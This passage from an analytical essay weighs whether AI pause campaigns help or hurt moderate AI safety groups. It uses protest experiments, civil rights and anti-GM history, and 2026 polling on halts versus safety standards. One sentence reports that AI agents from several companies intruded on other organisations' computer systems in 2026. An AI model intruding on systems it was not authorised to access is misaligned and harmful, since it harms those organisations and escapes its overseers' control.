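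A lawful march in London is much closer to the moderate protests in these experiments than to the extreme ones, so the findings apply better to Stop AI's blockades than to PauseAI. People who think pause campaigns do harm sometimes cite this research against PauseAI, which is the same mistake as citing Simpson and colleagues in PauseAI's favour.

Later work on climate protest separated people's views of the activists from their views of the cause more carefully. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, on 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade in which activists spray-painted the building. Participants in both experiments thought the disruptive activists less moral and supported them less. In the British experiment, which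 asked more detailed questions, the disruptive protest increased participants' concern about climate change and their intention to act on it, and didn't reduce support for the wider movement.

In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) isolated the effect of obstruction by changing as little else as possible. They showed 1,698 volunteers in Germany a news report of a climate protest that took place either in a park beside the transport ministry or on the street next to it, where it blocked traffic. Average support for the protesters' actions, on an 11-point scale, was 8.0 when the protest was in the park and 5.9 when it blocked traffic. The location did not change support for the protesters' demands or feelings towards Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group.

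One reason may be that Germans had already made up their minds about Last Generation, a group whose members glued themselves to roads. The group had been in the news for months, and 23% of the people who read about the protest in the park later said that it had blocked a street. Few people have such fixed ideas about AI protesters, so a first news report about them could change opinions more, in either direction.

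The largest experiment is the least favourable to radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered study in which 8,001 French citizens either read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The study also found no increase in support for a more moderate climate group.

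### How far the findings fit together

Most of these results are compatible because the researchers measured support for different things, which a single protest can affect differently. Suppose someone reads that Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. She may think less of Stop AI, as we would expect from nearly all the experiments. She may also warm to the Alliance for Secure AI, worry more about AI, and keep the same opinion of audits.

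People who see a disruptive Stop AI protest might worry more about AI but become more hostile to the group's demand. According to the University of Copenhagen (2025), Clara Vandeweerdt found this combination in climate protest. Disruptive protests made people rank climate change as a more important issue, but people who saw activists block a road to oppose new motorways became more likely to support the motorways. A similar response to AI protests could help moderates if the added concern leads people to support audits.

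But some of the disagreement is real. The French researchers asked directly about a moderate group, as Simpson and colleagues did. If the five versions of their experiment were about equal in size, each had some 1,600 people, which is enough to detect a gain of 0.14 standard deviations almost every time, so chance probably doesn't explain why they didn't find one. Perhaps the effect depends on the country or on how researchers describe the groups. The results on policy also differ, since extreme protest reduced support for climate policies in France but did not change support for the protesters' demands in Germany. A review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, likewise found that radicals can either strengthen or weaken moderates.

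How the moderates respond to the radicals may explain some of this. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment on 1,407 Austrian adults, found that a radical climate group increased support for a moderate one only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, and not when they endorsed them. People who read about the distancing saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more, which is the same mechanism Simpson and colleagues proposed.

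This can't be the whole explanation, because the moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments gained without saying anything about the radicals. Still, it supports the theoretical prediction that differentiation helps, and moderates can control whether they differentiate themselves. Steinhauser also did so in his response to the superintelligence bill, but he disagreed with a demand, while the Austrian moderates disowned actions such as vandalism. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates gain most by distinguishing their tactics from those of radicals, but PauseAI's methods are lawful, so moderates have little to disown.

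### From an online survey to AI politics

Every participant in these experiments reads about the protest. James Ozden, a protest researcher, objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that this removes the main advantage of radical action, which is that far more people hear about it. A blockade that slightly annoys each person who reads about it may still do more for a cause than a march that nobody notices. PauseAI, however, may be too small for most people to notice, in which case the experiments would overstate its effect.

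Participants read about the moderates within minutes of reading about the radicals. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes people more likely to contrast the two groups, and that after a longer gap, dislike of the radicals might worsen people's view of the moderates. The harm may also fade. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found an immediate backlash against disruptive animal rights protests, but notes that the organisation's other research suggests such backlashes don't last.

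*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, a study of 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments, found short-lived effects in both directions. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation increased, support for the more moderate Fridays for Future rose in news articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, and fell in comments at right-leaning ones. Neither pattern appeared over longer periods. The study was not an experiment, so something else may have driven both the coverage and the comments, but its results suggest that a reader's reaction to one article may not be a lasting change of mind.

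The choice of participants is a larger problem for applying these results to AI policy. They were students, volunteers and online survey panelists, and the researchers did not set out to study officials, company executives or machine learning engineers. Most participants judged invented organisations from a few simple paragraphs. They mostly reported attitudes and intentions, which required no sacrifice, unlike a company's decision to give METR access to a model.

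Existing experiments on AI were designed to answer different questions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a strongly polarising issue, focusing on what people know and believe about its economic effects. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) is more relevant because it found that Americans who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. A short text can evidently change how people feel about a halt, but this one described the misuse of AI, not a campaign against it, and the result doesn't show whether moderate groups gain or lose.

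An experiment that did test AI campaigners could give everyone the same description of a moderate group that wants independent audits of frontier models. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of five versions, in which the moderate group appears

- alone;
- beside a second moderate group;
- beside a lawful group that demands a global halt;
- beside a group that blocks an AI company's entrance to demand audits;
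- beside a group that blocks the entrance to demand a halt.

Comparing the lawful halt campaign with the second moderate group would isolate the effect of demanding a halt. Comparing it with the moderates alone would show whether the moderates are better off with the campaign than without it. Simpson and colleagues and Dasch and colleagues left this question open because their participants always read about two groups. A follow-up could vary whether the moderates criticise the campaign, whether an opponent calls audits the first step to a ban, and whether participants read the two descriptions a week apart.

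Experiments should measure support for an audit law and for public spending on AI testing, as well as for the moderate group. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes questions about slowing AI development and banning smarter-than-human AI, which researchers could use to test whether the campaign increases support for its own demand. They would have to write new questions about audits. They could also give participants a small sum and let them donate some of it to a real moderate group. *Do Words Matter* (2026) took a similar approach to climate activism by measuring support that required people to give something up.

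The researchers would need about 800 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. For an effect of 0.09, the rough estimate for lawful groups with radical demands, they would need about 1,900 per version, or 9,500 in all. They could recruit that many members of the public, since the French experiment was nearly as large, but not that many legislative staff or people at AI companies who decide on outside testing. With 100 of them per version, an experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly three times what Simpson and colleagues found.

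## Records and surveys from earlier movements

An experiment can show that reading about radicals changes what someone thinks of moderates, but not that donors then gave more money or that a government changed a law. Records from earlier movements cover both, but a lot else was changing while their radicals were active, so it is hard to tell how much the radicals contributed.

### Who paid for the civil rights movement

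In his 1984 article, Haines tested whether Black militancy caused a white backlash by comparing its rise between 1957 and 1970 with civil rights organisations' outside income from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. If there was a backlash, the moderates' income should have fallen.

Morgan reports that the moderates' outside income grew from 1957 and that the whole movement's income grew dramatically during the 1960s. But after 1965, income fell at the two most radical of Haines's seven organisations, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE). This split is the most informative part of the evidence, because growing sympathy for civil rights could explain why income rose across the movement, but not why donors left SNCC and stayed with the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP).

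The split was sharp in 1966. According to JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support Charged with Anti-Semitism*, a summary of a New York Times survey, contributions to Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) fell from $1.5 million in 1965 to under $1 million in 1966. SNCC was taking in 40 to 45% less than usual for the time of year. But the NAACP reported a new peak, and the much smaller Scholarship, Education and Defense Fund for Racial Equality raised $231,000 in ten months, compared with $175,000 in the whole previous year.

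Some of this money moved from one group to another, which raised the moderates' income but not the movement's total. Joseph Willen, a senior figure in New York's Jewish charities, complained that CORE no longer wanted to be interracial and said he had switched to the Urban League and the Scholarship fund. Other donors were reacting to a CORE official in Mount Vernon, New York, who had publicly said that Hitler had not killed enough Jews. Alan Gartner, formerly of CORE, gave a different reason: some white northerners who had paid to help Black people in the South were less generous once the movement turned to the North.

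Whether the 1966 figures support Haines also depends on whether King counts as a radical or a moderate. Haines placed the SCLC fifth of seven, nearer to SNCC than to the Urban League, and Social Change Lab cites it as an example of a radical organisation. But Malcolm X treated King as the moderate. The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes Malcolm X as saying in 1965 that if white people saw the alternative, "perhaps they'll be more willing to hear Dr. King". If King was a moderate, one of the most important moderates lost at least a third of his contributions just as Black Power was taking hold. The Future of Life Institute is also hard to classify, and donors who dislike the pause campaign might leave it for groups that have never called for a halt.

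Morgan points out that 46% of the outside income in Haines's book is estimated or missing, partly because CORE and the SCLC would not show Haines their complete accounts. The records of clear moderates such as the NAACP were much better, so the finding that moderate income rose is fairly secure. The comparison with the radicals is less certain, although the 1966 figures are consistent with it.

### Why one foundation changed its mind

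Even perfect accounts would not show why donors gave. The Rockefeller Archive Center has looked for reasons in the internal papers of the Ford Foundation, then the richest foundation in the world. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Ford's domestic grants related to African Americans rose from 2.5% to 40%. The Urban League got far more than any other civil rights group, while SNCC never got anything. In 1966 alone, Ford gave the Urban League $600,000 for a headquarters and $1.5 million for housing projects.

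Ford's papers contain the kind of evidence we would expect from a positive radical flank effect. In a 1965 report, staff hoped to "reduce the dominant role of the man in the street". As riots peaked in 1967 and Black Power groups made new demands, uneasy staff tried to strengthen the movement's moderates against its extremes.

But Ford's leadership had also changed. Henry Heald, president until 1966, was so cautious about race that staff considered the subject taboo. His successor, McGeorge Bundy, announced within months that equality for Black Americans was the country's most urgent domestic concern. Christopher Edley, the foundation's first Black programme officer, had already argued that the new Civil Rights Act needed money behind it. Ford also preferred long-established institutions in every field it funded, so it might have chosen the Urban League over SNCC even in a calmer decade.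 Militancy probably made Ford's grants larger and more urgent, but nobody can say by how much.

The grants had drawbacks for the movement. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis has shown that funders in the 1920s to 1940s drew the NAACP away from its work against lynching and towards education, which she calls "movement capture". Donors alarmed by a pause campaign might likewise pay moderate AI safety groups to do their least controversial work. If so, a count of grants would overstate the campaign's benefit.

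Ford also faced a backlash for funding radicals. In 1967 the foundation gave $475,000 to CORE's Cleveland chapter, partly to register voters in Black neighbourhoods. Months later the city elected Carl Stokes, the first Black mayor of a major American city, and critics accused Ford of swinging the vote. Congress questioned Bundy about the grant in 1969, and Ford never funded CORE again. But segregationists had already threatened to boycott Ford cars in 1966 because the foundation was helping civil rights groups at all, so some opponents were hostile whether or not it funded radicals.

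Haines also credited the radicals with legislation. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and two other laws from those years met long-standing demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, and Congress passed them during a racial crisis. The timing doesn't fit all the radicals he had in mind. Morgan names the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, but the Panthers formed in October 1966, after all four laws had passed.

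Later unrest may have lost votes for the movement. Omar Wasow, whose work Chenoweth and Schock summarise, studied thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s. Counties near violent protests voted more Republican, while those with more nonviolent protest voted more Democratic. Violent protest also made Americans more likely to name "law and order" as the country's top priority. Militancy could therefore have brought the moderates donations while losing them elections.

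### Campaigns with and without an armed flank

Studies of many movements give less support than Haines's study of one to the idea that radicals help moderates. The sociologist William Gamson examined 53 protest groups active in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Groups willing to use force tended to do better, but the presence of a more militant group did not improve a less militant group's chances.

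Chenoweth and Schock did a similar study worldwide. They recorded whether each of 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 had an armed group alongside it, either one that grew out of the campaign or a separate one in the same country.

| Armed group | Campaigns | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 53% |
| Grew out of the campaign | 29 | 41% |

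Overall, 46% of the campaigns with an armed flank succeeded, compared with 60% of those without. With so few campaigns, the difference could be due to chance. It remained statistically insignificant when Chenoweth and Schock controlled for factors such as the country's population size and how democratic it was.

A rough 95% confidence interval for this result runs from 33 points worse with an armed flank to 4 points better. The data therefore make a large general benefit unlikely but are consistent with substantial harm, so the common description of the result as "no effect" is too strong.

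The clearest sign of harm was in turnout. After adjusting for population, campaigns with an armed flank averaged about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one. Larger campaigns succeeded more often, and when the analysis took turnout into account, the apparent disadvantage of an armed flank shrank from about 15 points to 3. Armed groups may frighten people away from demonstrations, or members of campaigns that fail to attract crowds may be more likely to take up arms.

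To study cause and effect, Chenoweth and Schock compared four campaigns in which low turnout could not have caused the armed group to form. Armed groups did mostly harm in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa from 1952 to 1961, and both campaigns failed. Armed groups helped in some ways and hurt in others in the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and in South Africa from 1983 to 1994, and both campaigns won.

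Case studies point both ways, which isn't surprising, because an armed group can give a government an excuse to shoot at unarmed crowds but can also make it keener to settle with their leaders. Which effect matters more may depend on whether the government can survive a crackdown, as in Gupta's game. A historian of one campaign sees which effect was larger there, while an average over 106 campaigns combines them all. The War Prevention Initiative concludes in its digest of the study that the good and bad effects cancelled out, but Chenoweth and Schock offer this only as a possibility.

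The study involves armed groups and counts partial success as failure, and both are drawbacks when applying it to AI safety campaigns. AI moderates want partial successes such as audit laws, so a flank that reliably produced such laws would look useless by this measure.

Research on the American anti-abortion movement is closer to PauseAI's case. Chenoweth and Schock report Deana Rohlinger's finding that moderate groups could benefit from uncompromising groups' more extreme rhetoric, but had to distance themselves when extremists turned to violence. This evidence comes from only one movement, but it suggests that a radical position can help moderates without radical tactics.

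### Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade

Historical records rarely show what the same people thought before and after a protest. Social Change Lab was able to survey this in November 2022 because it knew in advance when the British climate group Just Stop Oil planned to spend a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Through the polling company YouGov, it questioned 1,741 people on November 4, just before the blockade, and reached 1,415 of them again between November 14 and 21. The study treated Friends of the Earth, which relies on petitions, lawsuits and local organising, as the moderate group.

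Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. On a seven-point scale, average support rose from 4.35 to 4.41, and how similar people felt to its activists rose from 3.98 to 4.06. These changes are small, and the UN climate summit COP27 began on November 6, so climate change was getting heavy news coverage anyway.

Social Change Lab found that people who said they had heard more about Just Stop Oil since the first survey also tended to support Friends of the Earth more and identify with it more. Each extra point of awareness, on a four-point scale, was associated with a rise of 0.09 points in support and 0.14 in identification. A link that strong would be unlikely to appear by chance.

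The size of the link matters more than its statistical significance. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by only 0.21 points, because 87% of people had heard of the group before the blockade. Multiplying that rise by the size of the link, 0.09, gives 0.02 points of extra support for Friends of the Earth, about a third of the total rise. So even if the whole link was causal, most of the rise in support came from something else. This may understate the blockade's effect a little, since people's reports of how much they have heard are imprecise, which tends to make such links look weaker than they are.

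The survey's main weakness is that it had no comparison group, since everyone in it had lived through the same fortnight. Someone who followed the climate news closely would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for unrelated reasons. Social Change Lab replies that general interest in the climate should also have raised these people's support for climate policies, but their support did not rise. This is reasonable, but news about campaigners could improve people's opinion of a familiar charity without changing their opinion of oil licences. A parallel survey in a country where COP27 was in the news but there was no blockade would have helped settle this.

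As in the experiments, the questionnaire may have created some of the contrast. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* shows that respondents read a description of Just Stop Oil, which used road-blocking as the example, directly above a description of Friends of the Earth and its petitions. Both descriptions included photographs.

Support for climate policies rose from 4.28 to 4.49 out of seven, but apparently not because of Just Stop Oil. People who had heard more about the group became, if anything, slightly less supportive, though this could easily be chance. Two of the three policies were about ending new oil and gas production, which was Just Stop Oil's own demand, and the third was a home insulation programme. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether the blockade helped moderate policies. A survey on AI should measure support for audits separately from support for a halt.

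There were also signs of polarisation. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for climate policies among people who felt close to Friends of the Earth, and less support among people who felt distant from it. This pattern was clear when Social Change Lab compared people with one another, but weak when it compared the same people before and after the blockade. The protests may have pushed people apart, or committed supporters and opponents may have already been paying more attention to Just Stop Oil.

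Insulate Britain had blocked the same motorway in the autumn of 2021. It is a poor guide to how people would react to PauseAI because its demand was modest, so any hostility was mostly about the traffic. An official could also fund insulation without seeming to accept anything extreme, whereas a partial concession to PauseAI might look like a first step towards a halt.

### How Europe restricted genetically modified crops

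European campaigners held back a profitable technology, genetically modified (GM) crops. At the start of the 1990s, GM crops were in about the same position as AI in the early 2020s, with excited investors, powerful companies and a public that knew little about the technology. Global sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, but by then most of Europe was closing its market to GM crops.

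Public opinion changed first. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. National governments began banning crops that the European Union had approved. In Britain, Friends of the Earth and others leafleted shoppers, and the supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998. The other big chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which amounted to an EU-wide moratorium into the early 2000s. In 2018 European farmers grew only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million.

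The movement's mainstream groups lobbied for stricter rules and labels, while its radicals blocked ships and tore up fields of experimental crops, sometimes in secret. Courts acquitted many of the radicals, who kept their ties to the mainstream groups. The radicals had a clear direct effect on field trials. Guarding a single British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000, and the number of trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although the moratorium itself must have discouraged many.

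It is harder to say whether the radicals helped the moderates. In terms of Gupta's game, the whole movement won without the moderates having to disown anyone. But the movement was also very lucky. Mad cow disease became a national scandal in Britain in March 1996, the month the first GM crops arrived in Europe, and scientists presented Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997. Neither had much to do with GM food, but both made people less willing to trust experts about what they ate. Green parties were also in several governments. Given these advantages, the moderates might have won even if no one had trampled crops.

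Field trials are how scientists learn what a GM crop does outdoors, so the victory also left people who wanted more testing before any decision with less of it. A halt to frontier AI might similarly limit some safety research, because evaluators could no longer study new models as companies built them. Pause campaigners would reply that a halt would also reduce the danger.

### How Staples chose a partner

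Staples is the clearest example of a company turning to moderates because of pressure from radicals. The Rainforest Action Network wanted it to sell more recycled paper, and Staples then asked the Environmental Defense Fund for help.

Staples approached the Environmental Defense Fund just after being threatened, so it probably had the threat in mind. If the Fund had instead been lobbying Staples for years, the deal might have owed little to the protests.

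However, Staples could easily switch to selling different paper, and its new partner could vouch for the change. Customers could also shop elsewhere, so bad publicity threatened sales. AI companies spend heavily now in the hope of much larger profits later, so losing some subscribers may not worry them much.

AI companies may worry more about their staff than their customers. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Like Staples, Google could make one concession and keep its business. The case suggests that a pause campaign might have more influence through the engineers it persuades than through customers, though it could just as easily lose those engineers by treating them as villains.

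### What carries over to AI

Just Stop Oil was a household name when Social Change Lab measured its effect, and the campaigns in Chenoweth and Schock's data drew tens of thousands of people. PauseAI is much less well known and much smaller, so the survey evidence applies to AI only if the demand for a halt becomes much better known. A small protest can still attract a lot of coverage, as GM campaigners did when they occupied Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes. But they also had the support of farmers, consumer groups and Green ministers, and the pause campaign has few allies of that kind besides Sanders.

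The number of decision-makers also matters. Anti-GM campaigners could press more than a dozen governments and several competing supermarkets, and once a few gave in, the rest came under pressure to follow. The EU's AI Act leaves member states less room to set their own rules, and only a few companies build the most capable AI models. American states can pass their own laws, but a company can train its models in another state.

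When so few people decide on grants, one of them can shift funding for reasons that have little to do with protest. A historian who had only the Ford Foundation's accounts might credit the riots with a change that owed a good deal to Bundy's arrival as president. AI safety also depends on a few large funders, so a jump in grants after a pause protest would be weak evidence of the protest's effect unless we also knew who made the decision and why.

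Supermarkets could replace GM maize with ordinary maize, and hardly any shoppers missed it. Halting frontier AI would deprive the companies of their main business and users of better products. This helps moderates by making audits look like a small concession, but it also makes a halt less likely, which weakens the threat of one. Funding may be a further difficulty. Some civil rights donors were generous while the burden of change fell on the South and less so when it came closer to home, and some of the people best placed to fund AI safety have made their money from AI.

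The older cases help least with international competition. Staples could buy recycled paper without its rivals' agreement. Europe could refuse GM crops while American farmers planted them, though this made its food somewhat more expensive and its seed industry weaker. Many American officials believe that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, China would gain a military and economic lead, which is why PauseAI asks for a treaty. As long as these officials think such a treaty is unachievable, they have little reason to fear a halt or make concessions to avoid one. The concern about losing a lead to China applies less to audits, because a company can keep developing its models while METR tests them.

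## Opinion surveys on pausing AI

The contrast effect works only if people find the demand for a halt extreme. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks, is "broadly popular with the US public". If he is right, the demand can't do much to make audits look mild or to discredit them.

Polls from 2025 and 2026 only partly support his claim. Most Americans prefer a halt over no rules, but far fewer choose a halt when safety standards or a slowdown are also options.

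### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, put the choice between a ban and standards to the same 1,007 likely voters in several ways on June 10–11, 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The proposed ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is close to PauseAI's demand. The proposed standards would require companies to guard against extreme risks, such as AI that helps people make bioweapons or escapes human control.

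Two polls in September 2026 were about speed instead. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives their wording and results. CBS News and YouGov asked what American companies should do about the speed of AI research and development. Quinnipiac University asked only about "powerful AI systems", and its answer options included stopping or slowing down "until their safety can be evaluated".

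| Poll (2026) | Sample | What people could choose | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% |
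| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down until then, keep the current pace, or move faster | 30% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Stop, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 12% |

Support for a ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was safety standards, though the Institute described the ban in almost the same words both times. So at least two-thirds of the people who preferred a ban to no regulation did not choose it over standards. Most of them seem to have chosen the ban to reject an unregulated industry.

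The 82% is the least informative figure in the table. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements, and this one mentioned no drawbacks. In the same poll, only 59% supported government safety testing of AI models, a much milder measure, but that question included critics' warnings about government influence and slower development. The difference in wording explains this gap much better than a preference among Americans for halting AI development over testing it.

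The September polls were only a week apart, and the gap between 12% and 30% is too large to be sampling error. Quinnipiac's question included a condition for ending the stop, while the CBS option did not. PauseAI's demand is also conditional, so Quinnipiac's figure is probably the better measure of support for it, while Stop AI's permanent ban is closer to the CBS option. However, a company might meet Quinnipiac's condition with a good set of tests, which would not satisfy PauseAI.

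Sponsors with a stake in the answer have published higher figures. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, and nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. In September 2026, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported majority support for the superintelligence bill nearly two weeks before Sanders and Casar formally introduced it (*68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). Few respondents can have known much about the bill beyond what the pollster told them.

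Polls can also inflate support for a slowdown by wording the alternative unfavorably. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of respondents wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, but the only other option was to go fast and make mistakes along the way.

### What the gap means for moderates

Within a single poll, the gap between support for a halt and support for moderate measures can depend on which options respondents are given. When the alternative was no regulation, 78% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents chose standards and 63% chose the ban, a gap of 15 points. When asked to choose between the two, respondents favored standards by 45 points. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports a large gap, with 30% wanting companies to stop and 86% supporting independent safety standards.

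The contrast effect and discredit by association both need a large gap to have much effect. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, even very unpopular demands did not clearly change how people saw the moderates. A temporary halt to AI development is more popular than those demands seem to have been, so demanding one is likely to have only a small effect, in either direction, on how the average American sees moderate AI groups.

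Public support also has limited room to grow. Gallup found that 72% of Americans want independent experts to run safety tests on AI systems, and MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In the experiments, radical methods increased support for moderate groups by 0.14 standard deviations. If a pause campaign increased support for such measures by the same amount, support of 66% would rise to about 71%, and support of 86% to about 89%. Two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by four or five points by chance, so pollsters could easily miss a change of this size.

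The polls offer more support for the idea that the threat of a ban makes officials accept moderate rules. If voters prefer a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, a legislature that does nothing is taking a risk. PauseAI would keep campaigning after an audit law passed, but the law might satisfy most of the voters it hopes to recruit.

According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of respondents would ban data centres from their area if the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% would do so if the data centres came with safety requirements.

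None of these polls tests the contrast effect. Pollsters could do so cheaply by asking respondents about both a ban and safety standards, with the ban first for half of them. If that half supported standards more than the other half did, hearing about the ban first would have made the standards look better.

### Agreeing is not the same as caring

People can support a pause without letting it affect their vote. Da Rui and Fournes argue that PauseAI should exist because private concern, however common, puts almost no pressure on politicians unless someone organises it.

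In May 2026, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). But people can call any number of issues urgent. When Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, only 11% picked AI in August, while 61% picked inflation and the cost of living in October (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

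But AI is rising quickly on that list. The share who included it grew from 7% in December 2025 to 16% in September 2026 and 21% in early October. Over the same period, the share who wanted more regulation grew only from 60% to 66%. The rise in priority probably helps moderates more than the rise in support, because most people already agreed with them.

Pause campaigners may have contributed to this, but other events contributed a lot. In the months before the October poll, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's chief executive then called for a slower pace of development, and President Trump rejected the idea. Each of these would have put AI in the news even without protests.

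### Did opinion move in 2026?

A single poll cannot show that a campaign had any effect. Repeated polls can show whether opinion changed during a campaign, but not why.

Support for slowing AI development was high before the pause campaign was large enough to have caused it. In August 2023, when PauseAI was only a few months old, 72% of American voters preferred to slow down AI development, according to a compilation of polls by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). The Future of Life Institute's open letter had appeared that March and may have had a small effect.

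In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found a clearer rise. The share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI grew from 62% in its 2023 survey to 72% in the next one. PauseAI was organising in Britain during those years, but millions of Britons were also using chatbots for the first time.

The best repeated survey of Americans ended too early to cover September 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, including 1,241 people who took part both times. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. The survey could detect larger changes, since opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who wanted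 more regulation rose by three points among Democrats and five among Republicans, so the parties did not move apart on the issue.

Polls from before and after September show more movement and signs of a partisan split. YouGov (2026) reported that 65% of adults in the Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1 said AI was advancing too quickly. In a poll of 1,381 registered voters on October 2–5, 71% said so. The share rose from 71% to 82% among Democrats but fell from 66% to 59% among Republicans, widening the gap between the parties from five points to 23. The second poll included only registered voters, which could explain some of the change, but probably not such a large shift in opposite directions.

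Other September polls found similar divisions about pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that AI is developing too fast. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats but 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Some Republicans evidently think AI is moving too fast but don't want companies to slow down, perhaps because Trump had argued a few days earlier that America needed to stay ahead of China.

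Moderate goals divided people less. In Labow's survey, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported more regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The parties were much further apart on Trump's handling of AI policy, which 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of.

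Moderates may keep Republican support for audits if they can keep audits separate from the arguments about slowing down AI and about Trump. Pause campaigners shouldn't be blamed for the partisan split that has appeared, because Democratic candidates were attacking Trump's resistance to AI regulation before the midterm elections, which would have divided the parties anyway. To separate the campaign's effect from that of the attacks, researchers would need to know whether Republicans who had heard about the pause campaign turned against audits more than similar Republicans who hadn't.

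### What AI researchers think

Researchers more clearly prefer moderate measures to a halt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 70% opposed halting research aimed at artificial general intelligence until full safety and control mechanisms exist. The sample was not random, but opposition was so broad that a more representative sample would probably have shown a lot of it too.

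In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Some 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but about 35% favoured slower progress than the current pace and about 38% favoured faster progress. People worried about AI may have been more willing to answer, in which case the whole field was less worried than these figures suggest.

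The same team had asked about safety research in earlier surveys. The share of researchers who wanted it to have a higher priority was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, after the March open letter. Most of the rise came before that letter, which was the first prominent call for a pause. The letter had no visible effect on researchers' support for safety work, although people who feared it would discredit that work by association might have expected support to fall.

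These surveys are old for this field, and the events of 2026 may have changed researchers' minds. Still, a halt probably looks more radical to researchers than to the public, partly because it would stop work that many of them do for a living. So the contrast effect and discredit by association could both be stronger among researchers than national polls suggest.

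## Funding, evaluations and regulation from March 2023 to August 2026

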